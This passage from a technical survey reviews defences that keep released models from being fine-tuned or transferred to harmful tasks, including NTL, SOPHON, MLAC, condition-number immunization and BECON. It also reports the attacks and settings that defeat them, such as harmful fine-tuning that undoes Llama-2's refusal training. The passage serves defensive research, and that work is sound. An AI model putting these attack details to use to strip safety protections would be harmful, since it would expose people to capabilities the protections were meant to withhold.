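| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | NTL | 9.8 | 27.2 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0 | 60.3 | 64.7 |
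| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | NTL | 11.0 | 37.7 | 39.8 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9 | 55.9 | 43.5 |
| VisDA renderings → photographs | NTL | 6.7 | 11.1 | 21.7 |
| VisDA renderings → photographs | CUTI-domain | 10.0 | 33.5 | 25.4 |

JailNTL's largest gain was 55.7 points, from 9.0% to 64.7%, against CUTI-domain. Its largest gain against the original NTL was 51.6 points. On VisDA the gain was only about 15 points, and TransNTL did better than JailNTL in two of the three tests against CUTI-domain. Xiang and colleagues attribute the differences to how hard it is to disguise one kind of image as another. STL-10 pictures have more detail than CIFAR-10 pictures, so turning STL-10 pictures into CIFAR-10 pictures is easier than the reverse, and disguising photographs as computer renderings is harder still.

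In the best case, redrawing the images without consulting the protected model gave 64.0%, compared with 64.7% with the model's guidance. Guidance helped more with the harder disguise, raising the result from 32.3% to 39.8% for NTL with CIFAR-10 restricted. An owner who runs an online service therefore can't count on spotting the attack by watching for odd queries, because the attacker may send none until the disguise is ready.

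### Hidden or removed

JailNTL is the clearest evidence about what NTL does to a model's knowledge. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever the model can do with a disguised STL-10 picture, it could already do at release. Xiang and colleagues also plotted the model's features and found that restricted images formed their own cluster, while their disguised versions fell among the authorised images. The model behaves as if a domain detector sat in front of an intact classifier, and the attack gets past the detector.

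TransNTL supports the same reading, though less directly, because fine-tuning could in principle teach the model something new. The recovered accuracy is unlikely to come mainly from the attacker's data, since the attacker supplies no restricted images and plain fine-tuning on the same source images does nothing. Neither paper's main results show how well the attacker would have done by fine-tuning a public ImageNet network on the same few source images. The protected networks also started from ImageNet weights, so only that comparison would show how much the attacker gains from having the protected model.

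The lower scores on VisDA are weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. A method that hid the knowledge poorly, without removing any of it, would also produce them, and TransNTL raised the CUTI-domain model's score on the same photographs to 33.5%, about as high as an unprotected model's.

In these benchmarks, training could not really remove the restricted knowledge, because a useful model must recognise cats in CIFAR-10, and STL-10 shows the same animal in sharper pictures. A hazardous capability is different, since a model could be good at most of biology and know little about enhancing pathogens. However, the NTL loss does not require that knowledge to be absent. $L_A$ depends only on the model's answers to restricted inputs, so it takes the same value whether the knowledge behind them is removed or only suppressed. If anything, the MMD term favours suppression, because it rewards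 features that make the domain easy for the rest of the network to identify.

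## Training against a simulated fine-tuner

The NTL loss measures only how a model answers at release. Non-fine-tunable learning also includes in the loss how the model would answer after further training, by simulating a fine-tuning attacker throughout the protection process.

### Two nested loops

This procedure inverts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a 2017 technique for finding starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. In MAML, an inner loop trains a copy of the model on a sample task, and an outer loop changes the starting weights so that the copy ends with a lower error. The defender keeps the inner loop but changes the starting weights so that the copy ends with a higher error, while ordinary training preserves accuracy on the source domain. If $\phi(\theta)$ stands for the weights that a fine-tuning procedure $\phi$ produces from $\theta$, the goal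 is

$$\min_\theta\; L_S(\theta) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[L_R(\phi(\theta))\big]$$

$L_S$ is the error on the source domain, $L_R$ is the error on the restricted domain, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The average is over the fine-tuning procedures the defender simulates. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes non-transferable learning as the special case in which $\phi$ leaves the weights unchanged.

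Suppose that a two-class model gives the wrong answer to every restricted input with 99% confidence. Its error before fine-tuning is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, which overstates the protection because a few steps of training could reverse the output layer. The model would then give the right answer with 99% confidence, and its error would drop to about 0.01. The two-loop objective uses this error after fine-tuning, so the outer loop continues to search for weights that can't be reversed so easily.

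The outer update is expensive to calculate. With a single inner step at learning rate $\alpha$, the fine-tuned weights are $\phi(\theta) = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_R(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_R(\phi(\theta)) = (I - \alpha H)\,\nabla L_R(\phi(\theta))$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Each further inner step adds another factor of this kind, and working backwards through the steps requires keeping them all in memory. A common shortcut, the first-order approximation, drops $\alpha H$. The defender then computes the gradient at the fine-tuned copy and applies it directly to the original weights, as if fine-tuning moved the model by the same amount wherever it started.

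### Blocking gender but not profession

Henderson and colleagues built their task-blocking method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), on this scheme. The model has a feature extractor and a small output layer, or head, for each task. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the extractor and the harmful task's head for $K$ steps on harmful data.
2. Measure the harmful-task error after each of those steps, using a separate batch of data, and average the results.
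3. Update the original extractor to raise that average and lower the error on the permitted task.
4. Update the harmful head and the simulated attacker's learning rate in the opposite direction, to lower the harmful-task error.

The last step keeps the simulated attacker effective. Without it, the extractor could appear well protected only because the attacker used a poor learning rate.

Henderson and colleagues also guard against swapped labels, which are a particular risk when a task has only two classes. Before computing the harmful-task error, they find the linear rescaling of the copy's outputs that best fits the true labels, with coefficients between −1 and 1. If the copy has learned the task with the labels swapped, the rescaling swaps them back and the error is low. This calibration improved blocking modestly on average.

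Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They wanted the model to remain adaptable to identifying a person's profession but not to inferring gender, which stood in for more harmful uses such as a government sorting people by religion or sexual orientation. A randomly initialised model could reach over 90% accuracy on gender from ten of the original texts, so pre-training gave little advantage for MLAC to remove. The researchers therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" to make the task harder.

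The protected model was BERT-tiny, a small version of Google's BERT language model, and protection took 50,000 rounds. The attacker then had 50 fine-tuning trials, and software chose the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and layers to freeze based on the results of earlier trials. The attacker could also compare trials on the whole evaluation set, which gives far more guidance than someone with a handful of examples would have. Henderson and colleagues repeated the search six times with different data.

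After fine-tuning, the protected model inferred gender about as well as a randomly initialised one at every amount of data tested, so its data advantage was close to zero. Simulating 16 inner steps was enough to protect against an attacker who could take up to 1,000. This is encouraging because simulating 1,000 steps for every outer update would take far more compute.

A comparison with adversarial censoring, an older technique, suggests that MLAC's effect depends on its inner loop. Adversarial censoring trains a classifier to detect gender from the model's features and changes the features to make this harder. It amounts to MLAC without inner steps or calibration, and it did not visibly affect the attacker's results after fine-tuning.

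The experiment was small. The defender and the attacker drew their data from the same collection, so the results do not show whether blocking holds against a different dataset for the same task. The experiment also did not include adapters such as LoRA. The protected model learned to identify professions from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this and leave to later work the question of how well the model adapts to other harmless tasks.

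The protected weights can be thought of as sitting in a local minimum of the harmful task's loss, where training gets stuck before it reaches a good solution. An attacker could escape by resetting part of the network, but this discards some of what the model learned in pre-training. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how much the attacker has to reset.

### How SOPHON rehearses the attack

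SOPHON applies the two-loop idea to larger image models. Deng and colleagues start from a finished model and alternate between training it to resist fine-tuning and reinforcing its normal performance.

To suppress fine-tuning, the defender picks a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size between 50 and 250, and either keeps the final layer or replaces it with random weights. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model for 50 steps and measures its error on separate restricted data after each step. The defender then updates the original using the weighted sum of these errors and the first-order approximation, which saves computation. Finally, the defender trains the original for one step on source data to reinforce normal performance.

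Deng and colleagues repeated this cycle 800 times. They used three graphics processors, each running one simulated attack per cycle, so protecting a model took about 120,000 simulated training steps.

### Losses that settle down

The outer loop has to make the copy worse at the restricted task, but cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is poorly suited to this. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size $1 - p$. Ordinary training settles because the gradient shrinks as $p$ rises towards 1. When the defender maximises the loss, $p$ falls and the gradient grows, from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, so training never settles.

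The original NTL put a cap on the loss to deal with this. Deng and colleagues instead give the defender something to minimise. Their inverse cross-entropy is

$$L_{ICE} = -\log(1 - p)$$

with a gradient of size $p$ on the correct label's score. As the model gets worse, the gradient falls from 0.9 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, and training converges.

Their other loss for classifiers is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, which is lowest when the model gives every label the same probability. With $C$ labels, the gradient on each label's score is $\hat{y}_i - 1/C$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability of label $i$, so it is zero when the predictions are uniform.

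A diffusion model makes a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise in an image and removing it. Maximising the error of that prediction causes the same runaway growth as maximising cross-entropy. For image generators they therefore chose a "denial-of-service" loss, which is the average squared size of the predicted noise. Minimising it trains the model to predict no noise, and avoids runaway growth because the gradient shrinks as the predictions approach zero.

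Deng and colleagues show five runs with ordinary cross-entropy in which the loss jumped, diverged or became undefined. They used the two replacement losses for classifiers more than 200 times without instability.

Inverse cross-entropy requires labels and blocks one task. A defender could use it to stop a model from inferring race from photographs of faces without blocking other uses of the same photographs. KL-to-uniform requires only the photographs and suppresses every classification task on them. It also seems less likely to leave useful information in the model. A model can output uniform probabilities without detecting the correct label, but it has to detect that label to keep the label's probability near zero on every image, as inverse cross-entropy requires.

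Some results confirm this concern. When the attacker used low learning rates on CIFAR-10, the protected model scored about 1%, compared with 10% for guessing, so it was still avoiding the right answer.

### What the attacker recovers

The main test used CAFormer, a network with 53.9 million weights, trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. CIFAR-10 was the restricted domain. The defender got half of its training images and the attacker got the other half, fine-tuning for 20 passes. The table gives final CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. Training from scratch reached 62.7%.

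| Starting model | Train all weights | Replace last layer, train only that | Replace last layer, train all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| NTL | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

Based on the attacker's best result in each row, the data advantage is 22.4 points for the unprotected model, 24.0 for the NTL model and −47.5 for the SOPHON model. By this measure, NTL offered no protection against fine-tuning, while SOPHON easily met the standard for task blocking. Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.6% to 96.2%.

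The results were similar with four other restricted datasets, where fine-tuning never raised the protected model's accuracy above 19.6%. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, accuracy was exactly 19.6% on every pass. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it stayed at 11.3% for 15 passes. A model would get those scores by answering "1" to every image, because 1 is the most common digit in both test sets. The protected network had probably collapsed to a constant answer, and fine-tuning did not change it.

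These attacks all used momentum, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) whose steps shrink when gradients are small. Adam and Adadelta divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so small gradients slow them much less. With these optimisers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising after 20 passes, and Deng and colleagues extended the attack to 50. Final accuracy was 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, which they reported as 10.1 and 13.4 points above training from scratch.

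The best attack therefore raises the data advantage from −47.5 to +13.4. An unprotected model fine-tuned with Adam reached 90.1%, about 25 points above training from scratch, so SOPHON removed a little under half of that advantage. The protection also withstood Adam for thousands of steps before failing, although the defender had simulated only 50 steps at a time.

SOPHON did slow the attack. Training from scratch with Adadelta reached 59.7% in five passes, while the protected model needed 20 to reach 56.4%. An attacker who would settle for 56% is therefore better off starting from scratch, which is what task blocking requires. With this much data, though, an attacker can reach 75% from the protected model but not from scratch. Deng and colleagues estimate that this takes 40 to 50 passes rather than three or four, about ten times the effort.

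Averages also hide some successful attacks. With Adagrad, another optimiser that adapts its step sizes, the extended attack averaged 49.8% over five runs with a standard deviation of 32.4 points, so some runs succeeded while others stayed near chance. A learning rate of 0.01 gave 39.2% with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. Deng and colleagues regard that rate as too high for fine-tuning, and it was also unreliable on the unprotected model (41.9%). But an attacker can repeat the run and keep the best result.

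The choice of optimiser can matter even more in tests on language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports relearning experiments in which basic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, including one that had never trained on the removed material. Such an attack can't be used to tell strong protection from weak. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the attack using momentum did work on the unprotected model, taking it to 85%, but it was not the strongest attack.

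For image generation, they trained a diffusion model on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 and restricted its adaptation to CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Over 20 passes of fine-tuning, the protected model's error in predicting noise fell from 0.990, about what a model would get by always predicting zero, to 0.705, and it was still falling when the test ended. Training from scratch reached 0.479. *Patronus* (2025) argues that methods of this kind do not transfer easily to text-to-image systems, which have several components and far more pre-trained knowledge.

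### Pruning and architecture search

Other methods try to withstand fine-tuning without simulating it step by step. Ding, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Non-transferable Pruning*, set selected weights to zero, aiming to remove those that matter for the restricted domain but not for the source. They start from an NTL-style loss. Since a model can reach a high error by attaching the wrong labels to perfectly good features, which fine-tuning quickly corrects, they add a term that blurs the features:

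$$R = \gamma\,\frac{\text{distance between the classes' average features}}{\text{spread of features within each class}}$$

Minimising $R$ moves the classes together and scatters the images within each class. The algorithm alternates between training the weights on this combined loss and setting small weights to zero, until up to 99% of them are zero. An attacker can make the zeroed weights trainable again but has to learn their values from new data.

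Ding and colleagues measure success by fine-tuning the released model on different amounts of restricted data and plotting accuracy against the amount, on a logarithmic scale. They plot a second curve for training from scratch and take the area between the two, which they call SLC-AUC. This is close to averaging the data advantage over several dataset sizes. A negative area means the released model is a worse starting point than random weights.

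They report an average of −0.54 across their pairs of domains. For the twenty pairings of digit datasets on one network, their figures average −0.40, compared with +1.04 for the original NTL. But the area was about +0.5 in both directions between SVHN and the synthetic digits of SYN-D, which look alike. Pruning could not remove what the restricted task needed without also removing what the source task needed.

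*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) uses sparsity earlier, during language model pre-training. The developer identifies a sparse subset of the weights, concentrates training on it, and releases all the weights without revealing the subset. An outsider then has to fine-tune every weight, which fits poorly with how the model was trained and makes learning unstable.

Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024), in *ArchLock*, look for a network architecture that learns the source task well and other tasks badly. Their reasoning is that fine-tuning can rewrite any weight but leaves the architecture as it is. For an architecture $a$ and possible attacker tasks $T_i$, they want

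$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; L_S(a, W^*_S) - \beta \sum_i L_{T_i}(a, W^*_{T_i})$$

where $W^*_{T_i}$ are the best weights that training can find for that architecture and task. This has the same two levels as SOPHON, except that the inner level is a complete training run and the outer level chooses the architecture.

Training every candidate on every task would take far too much computation, so Zhou and colleagues train a model to predict which of two architectures will do better on a given task. This predictor learns from quick measurements that don't require training the architectures. The researchers represent each task as a vector and, when they don't know the attacker's task, generate vectors with a chosen similarity to the source task's. An evolutionary search then favours architectures that rank high on the source task and low on the others, giving the source task double weight.

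The search reportedly reduced performance on other tasks by up to 30% on one benchmark and 50% on another, while performance on the source task dropped by less than 2%. These figures come from benchmark tables of architectures trained separately on each task, so they measure how well an architecture can learn a task, not how much a pre-trained model's weights help an attacker. An attacker could also use the released model's outputs to train a network with a different architecture.

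*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) changes the architecture of an existing model. It replaces some layers with deep stacks of thin ones and trains the stacks to reproduce the original model's behaviour. Fine-tuning needs a backward pass through the whole stack, which takes disproportionately more memory and computation than running the model.

### Fifteen attacks on five methods

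Hong and colleagues published the NTLBench benchmark with their survey. It compares NTL, CUTI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain, a later version of CUTI-domain. For the attacks, they used two datasets that share their classes, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They used VGG-13, an older image network, without the batch normalisation layers that usually make training more stable. The attacker had 10% of the training data and could make up to 50 passes over it.

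Five attacks use source data. Four of these are kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, and the fifth, TransNTL, trains on damaged source images. Another four attacks use ordinary fine-tuning on labelled restricted data. The remaining six use restricted images without labels, mostly by treating the model's own predictions as provisional labels and refining them. The table gives percentage accuracy on the restricted domain.

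| Attack | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | SOPHON | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 24.8 | 11.3 |
| **Source data** | | | | | |
| Train all weights | 9.8 | 10.9 | 10.1 | 32.2 | 11.3 |
| Train last layer | 9.9 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 23.8 | 11.3 |
| Replace last layer, train all | 9.8 | 10.6 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 11.4 |
| Replace last layer, train only that | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 23.3 | 11.3 |
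| TransNTL | 44.3 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| **Labelled restricted data** | | | | | |
| Train all weights | 17.6 | 8.8 | 53.3 | 72.9 | 58.4 |
| Train last layer | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| Replace last layer, train all | 37.8 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 68.5 | 53.1 |
| Replace last layer, train only that | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 12.1 |
| **Unlabelled restricted data** | | | | | |
| SHOT | 29.6 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 56.7 | 11.3 |
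| CoWA | 12.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 26.1 | 11.3 |
| NRC | 19.8 | 35.5 | 12.1 | 55.6 | 12.2 |
| PLUE | 52.8 | 63.8 | 20.1 | 41.1 | 43.6 |
| AdaContrast | 9.8 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 33.4 | 11.3 |
| DIFO | 9.2 | 9.2 | 42.1 | 51.3 | 10.4 |

Every method fails against at least one attack. The best attack on each method reaches between 52.8% and 72.9% on the restricted domain, compared with 65.7% for an ordinary unprotected model without any fine-tuning. Most of the fifteen attacks do little against most of the methods, so a defender who tried only a few of them could easily conclude that a model was safe.

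Fine-tuning on labelled data never takes CUTI-domain above 15.9%, but PLUE takes it to 63.8% without using any labels. PLUE corrects each image's provisional label using similar images and gives less weight to uncertain ones. An attacker who has labels can ignore them and run PLUE, so the 15.9% is a poor guide to what that attacker could achieve.

Fine-tuning all of CUTI-domain's weights on labelled restricted data also cut its accuracy on the source domain from 85.1% to between 10.1% and 13.3%, which is about chance for ten classes. The network no longer worked on either domain, so the attacker's training run probably failed for reasons that better settings might have fixed.

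The DIFO attack takes guidance from a separate image-and-text model, so some of its accuracy may come from that model rather than from the protected one.

### Why SOPHON's results disagree

In Deng and colleagues' main test, SOPHON kept restricted accuracy at or below 15.2%, while the NTL model's rose to 86.7%. The ranking reversed in NTLBench, where the same kinds of fine-tuning raised restricted accuracy to 72.9% for SOPHON and only 37.8% for NTL.

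The network's architecture alone can't explain this. Deng and colleagues also protected a VGG network, the same family NTLBench used, and it stayed at 18.0% after 20 passes of fine-tuning with momentum. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because their attacker had more of the restricted training set than NTLBench's did, half compared with a tenth.

A more likely explanation is that SOPHON was only partly trained in NTLBench. Before any attack, its restricted accuracy was already 24.8%, compared with 10.5% for Deng and colleagues' VGG network, and its source accuracy was only 69.5%. Hong and colleagues trained each method for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data) and tried five values around its original settings. Deng and colleagues started from a finished model and ran tens of thousands of simulated attack steps. Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs an extremely high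 number of epochs. A defence that works only with so much training and tuning is less useful in practice.

The choice of domains probably contributed too. ImageNette contains things like churches, parachutes and golf balls, so a model can keep recognising them while losing much of what it would need for the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. In NTLBench both domains contain the same animals and vehicles, so each step that preserves source accuracy also restores features useful for the restricted domain. This would explain why fine-tuning SOPHON on source images alone raised its accuracy on the restricted domain from 24.8% to as much as 38.1%. Ding and colleagues had the same difficulty with similar digit datasets.

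The length of the attack and the optimiser may explain much of the rest. NTLBench allowed 50 passes, and its attack reached 72.9%. Deng and colleagues' own 50-pass attacks reached slightly more, 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. Hong and colleagues do not state which optimiser or learning rate their attacks used, so it isn't clear how similar the two tests were. Still, both papers contain evidence that a persistent attacker can get past SOPHON.

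NTL's low score in NTLBench is weaker evidence that NTL protects a model than SOPHON's high score is that SOPHON fails to, because fine-tuning ruined the NTL model's performance on both domains, as it did with CUTI-domain, and Deng and colleagues' attack raised NTL above 84% on a different network. NTLBench also lacks two comparisons that would show how much the protected weights helped the attacker: training from scratch on the same 10% of the data, and fine-tuning an unprotected model on it. Without them, SOPHON's 72.9% can't show how much data an attacker saves by starting from the protected weights.

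## Making harmful training slow

Simulating attacks takes a lot of computing power, and a simulation covers only the kinds of training the defender thought to include. Other methods reshape the loss around the released weights so that gradient descent on harmful data needs many more steps. They rely on the basic result in optimisation that the loss's curvature in its sharpest direction limits how fast training can move in all the others.

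### Why curvature sets the speed

Gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate times the slope of the loss. Consider a loss with just two weights, lowest when both are zero:

$$L(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100\,a^2 + b^2)$$

Its Hessian has 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so the loss curves 100 times as sharply along $a$ as along $b$. The condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the Hessian's largest singular value to its smallest, is 100. With learning rate $\eta$, one step turns $a$ into $(1 - 100\eta)\,a$ and $b$ into $(1 - \eta)\,b$.

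The learning rate has to stay below 0.02. At 0.03, each step multiplies $a$ by −2, and training diverges. At 0.01, a single step brings $a$ to zero, but $b$ shrinks by only 1% a step and takes 459 steps to reach a hundredth of its starting value. If the curvature along $a$ were 10,000, the learning rate that brings $a$ to zero in one step would be 0.0001, and $b$ would take about 46,000 steps. With equal curvature in both directions, one step at the right learning rate would bring both $a$ and $b$ to zero.

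For bowl-shaped losses in general, the number of steps that plain gradient descent may need grows in proportion to $\kappa$. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* discusses a faster option for attackers, a form of momentum called Nesterov's accelerated method, for which the number of steps grows only with the square root of the largest curvature. If the curvature is made a hundred times sharper, an attacker using this method needs about ten times as many steps.

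### Stretching the features of harmful data

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this result to define immunization against a simple attack called linear probing. The attacker freezes the released feature extractor and trains only a new linear layer on its output. To keep the mathematics exact, they let the extractor be a single square matrix $\theta$, which turns the inputs $X$ into features $X\theta$, and they measure the attacker's error by squared differences. Up to a constant factor, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is then

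$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top K\,\theta, \qquad K = X^\top X$$

$K$ describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. It doesn't include the labels, so the defender needs only examples of harmful inputs, and the slowdown applies to every task that uses those inputs.

An immunized extractor must make the condition number much larger for harmful data, and no larger for permitted data, than it is when training on the raw inputs. It must also keep the model's performance on the permitted task. In the linear case, any invertible $\theta$ meets this last requirement, because the permitted task's own linear layer can reverse it.

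Suppose the inputs have two features. $K$ has diagonal entries 1 and 100 for the permitted data and 100 and 1 for the harmful data, so both condition numbers are 100. The defender chooses a $\theta$ that shrinks the second feature to a tenth of its size. The permitted Hessian now has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, which is ideal for training. The harmful Hessian has 100 and 0.01, so its condition number rises to 10,000.

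The trick works only if the two datasets vary in different ways. If one $K$ were a multiple of the other, every $\theta$ would give both tasks the same condition number. A $\theta$ can sometimes serve both aims even when the main directions of the two datasets line up in the same order, although Zheng and colleagues state that none can. For example, if each $K$ is diagonal, with entries 10,000 and 1 for the permitted data and 4 and 1 for the harmful data, shrinking the first feature to a hundredth of its size lowers the permitted condition number from 10,000 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 4 to 2,500.

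To find a suitable $\theta$ by training, they add two terms to the ordinary loss. If $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average squared singular value of a Hessian, the terms are

$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\big), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2\big)}$$

Training minimises $R_{\text{well}}$ on the permitted task's Hessian, which pulls its singular values together, and $R_{\text{ill}}$ on the harmful task's Hessian, which pushes them apart. For example, $R_{\text{ill}}$ is 0.5 for singular values of 3 and 1, but about 0.17 for 5 and 1. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either term alone always moves the condition number in the intended direction, provided that the largest or smallest singular value is unique. The proof does not cover the combined update that the method uses,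 so the balance between the terms has to be tuned.

### Results on linear models and deep networks

Zheng and colleagues measure success by the relative immunization ratio. They calculate the factor by which the condition number changes for the harmful task and divide it by the same factor for the permitted task. In the two-feature example, the condition number grew 100-fold for the harmful task and fell to a hundredth of its original value for the permitted one, so the ratio is 10,000.

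Their linear tests used house-sales data and 90 pairs of digit-recognition tasks from MNIST. For the house sales, the permitted task was to predict the lot area and the harmful task was to predict the sale price. For deep networks, they used ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and changed only the last one or two blocks. The harmful task for these networks was to recognise car models (Cars) or the country where a photograph was taken (Country211). The ratios in the table are averages over several runs, so they can differ from the quotient of the two preceding columns.

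| Model and harmful task | Harmful condition number, multiplied by | Permitted condition number, multiplied by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | 18.9 | 0.05 | 356 |
| Linear, MNIST pairs | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70 |
| ResNet18, Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| ResNet18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 |
| ViT, Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 |
| ViT, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 |

The ratio can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a method can raise it just by making the permitted task easier. On house prices, a simpler method that directly optimised the difference between the two condition numbers scored 93, although the condition number for the harmful task had grown only 1.5-fold. The harmful column is a better measure of how much an attacker is slowed. For ResNet18 with car models, a 2.4-fold increase means at most about 2.4 times as many steps of plain gradient descent. Protection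 also lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 68.2% to 62.4%. The ViT had larger increases, and its ImageNet accuracy rose slightly.

A bigger weakness is that an attacker doesn't have to use gradient descent here. Fitting a linear layer by squared error is ordinary least squares, which standard linear algebra solves exactly. With the 79 inputs of the house-price data, this takes a fraction of a second, however badly the defender has stretched the features. The attacker could also rescale the features so that they vary equally in every direction, which brings the condition number back to 1. The method is therefore more interesting as a clear account of when selective slowing is possible than as a defence against linear probing. Its theory also doesn't cover attackers who retrain the whole network.

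### When a large condition number fails to slow training

The earlier example also shows a problem with relying on the condition number. At $a = b = 1$, the loss is 50.5. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 removes the whole contribution of $a$ and cuts the loss by 99%, to 0.49, although the weights are still hundreds of steps from their best values. An attacker who needs a harmful model that works, but not the best possible one, is nearly finished.

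Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make this correction in general form. The classical result gives an upper limit on how far training can be from its goal after $t$ steps. A limit that falls slowly doesn't prevent training from going much faster. To guarantee that training is slow, a defender needs a lower limit, and they derive one for strongly convex losses. For small learning rates it is

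$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L^* \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t+1}\big(L(\theta_0) - L^*\big) \;-\; c\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t-i}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

$L^*$ is the lowest possible harmful loss, so the left side is how much further the attacker can reduce the loss, and $c$ grows with the learning rate. With a large condition number $\kappa$, the first term on the right shrinks very slowly. The sum subtracts the squared gradients from the attacker's training. If they are large, the right side falls towards or below zero and guarantees nothing. The defender therefore needs both a large condition number and a plateau, where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

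Neither a plateau nor a sharply curved direction is enough on its own to slow harmful training. If there is only a plateau, the attacker can raise the learning rate and cross it in larger steps. A sharply curved direction makes large steps diverge, but training can still be fast if most of the harmful loss lies along that direction.

### Training a plateau into a language model

Nguyen and colleagues built both conditions into a method called BECON. To create the plateau, BECON takes a step of fixed length $\rho$ down the harmful gradient and penalises the resulting drop in the harmful loss $L$. For small $\rho$ the drop is about $\rho\,\|\nabla L\|$, so the penalty shrinks the gradient. BECON gives more weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most.

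Computing the Hessian of a model with billions of weights is infeasible, so BECON estimates the largest and smallest curvature from gradients. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, computes a gradient for each group, and uses the largest and smallest squared gradients as proxies. Training raises the largest and lowers the smallest. Another term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so that the plateau forms around a safe model rather than one that has already learned the harmful task.

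Raising the largest gradient conflicts with the plateau term, which is meant to make gradients small, so the combination may not have the effect the theory requires. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by tracking one adapter matrix in a 600-million-parameter model. Its largest curvature rose during protection and its smallest fell, as intended.

Their main experiments imitate a fine-tuning service. A user submits 1,000 examples, of which 20% are harmful questions and answers and the rest come from a harmless task. The researchers then ask the fine-tuned model 699 malicious questions and measure the share of its answers that a moderation model flags. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, the share was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the condition-number terms added, 10.4% with the plateau term added and 3.7% with both.

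These figures suggest that most of the reduction comes from the plateau, but this case was unusually favourable to it. The researchers tested four models on three harmless tasks. In the other eleven combinations, the condition-number terms alone achieved at least 72% of the full method's reduction, and in one they outperformed it. For Llama-2-7B on a movie-review task, either part alone reduced the share from 36.3% to about 13%, and both together reduced it to 11.2%. The two parts overlap much more than the theory would suggest.

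Adapting the 2025 method to the same model didn't help. The flagged share was 38.6% on movie reviews and 27.8% on mathematics, slightly worse than with no immunization. This fits the argument that a large condition number isn't enough. However, the adapted version used the curvature of a linear layer on top of the model, not the curvature of the weights the attacker trained.

Attackers who hold the weights can train on purely harmful data with any settings they like. After five passes of LoRA training at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, only 1.0% of BECON's answers were harmful, but this rose to 27.5% after 20 passes and 50.2% after 50. At higher learning rates, five passes were enough to reach 34.3% (at $5 \times 10^{-5}$) and 47.9% (at $10^{-4}$). Steep curvature should have made training diverge at these rates, so BECON evidently didn't raise the curvature enough. Nguyen and colleagues conclude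 that their method slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

The theory helps explain why. The sum in the lower limit covers the attacker's entire path, but BECON flattens the loss only within a short step of the released weights, so the limit guarantees little once the attacker leaves that flat region.

BECON also slowed relearning. An unlearning method had lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 26%. Three passes of fine-tuning on the removed material raised accuracy to 51%, but it stayed at 26% when BECON's terms were added during unlearning. With 60 examples of the material, the attacker reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it. These attacks were mild and used a single learning rate, and the tests on harmful answers show how much the choice of learning rate can matter.

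### Inflating singular values without changing the output

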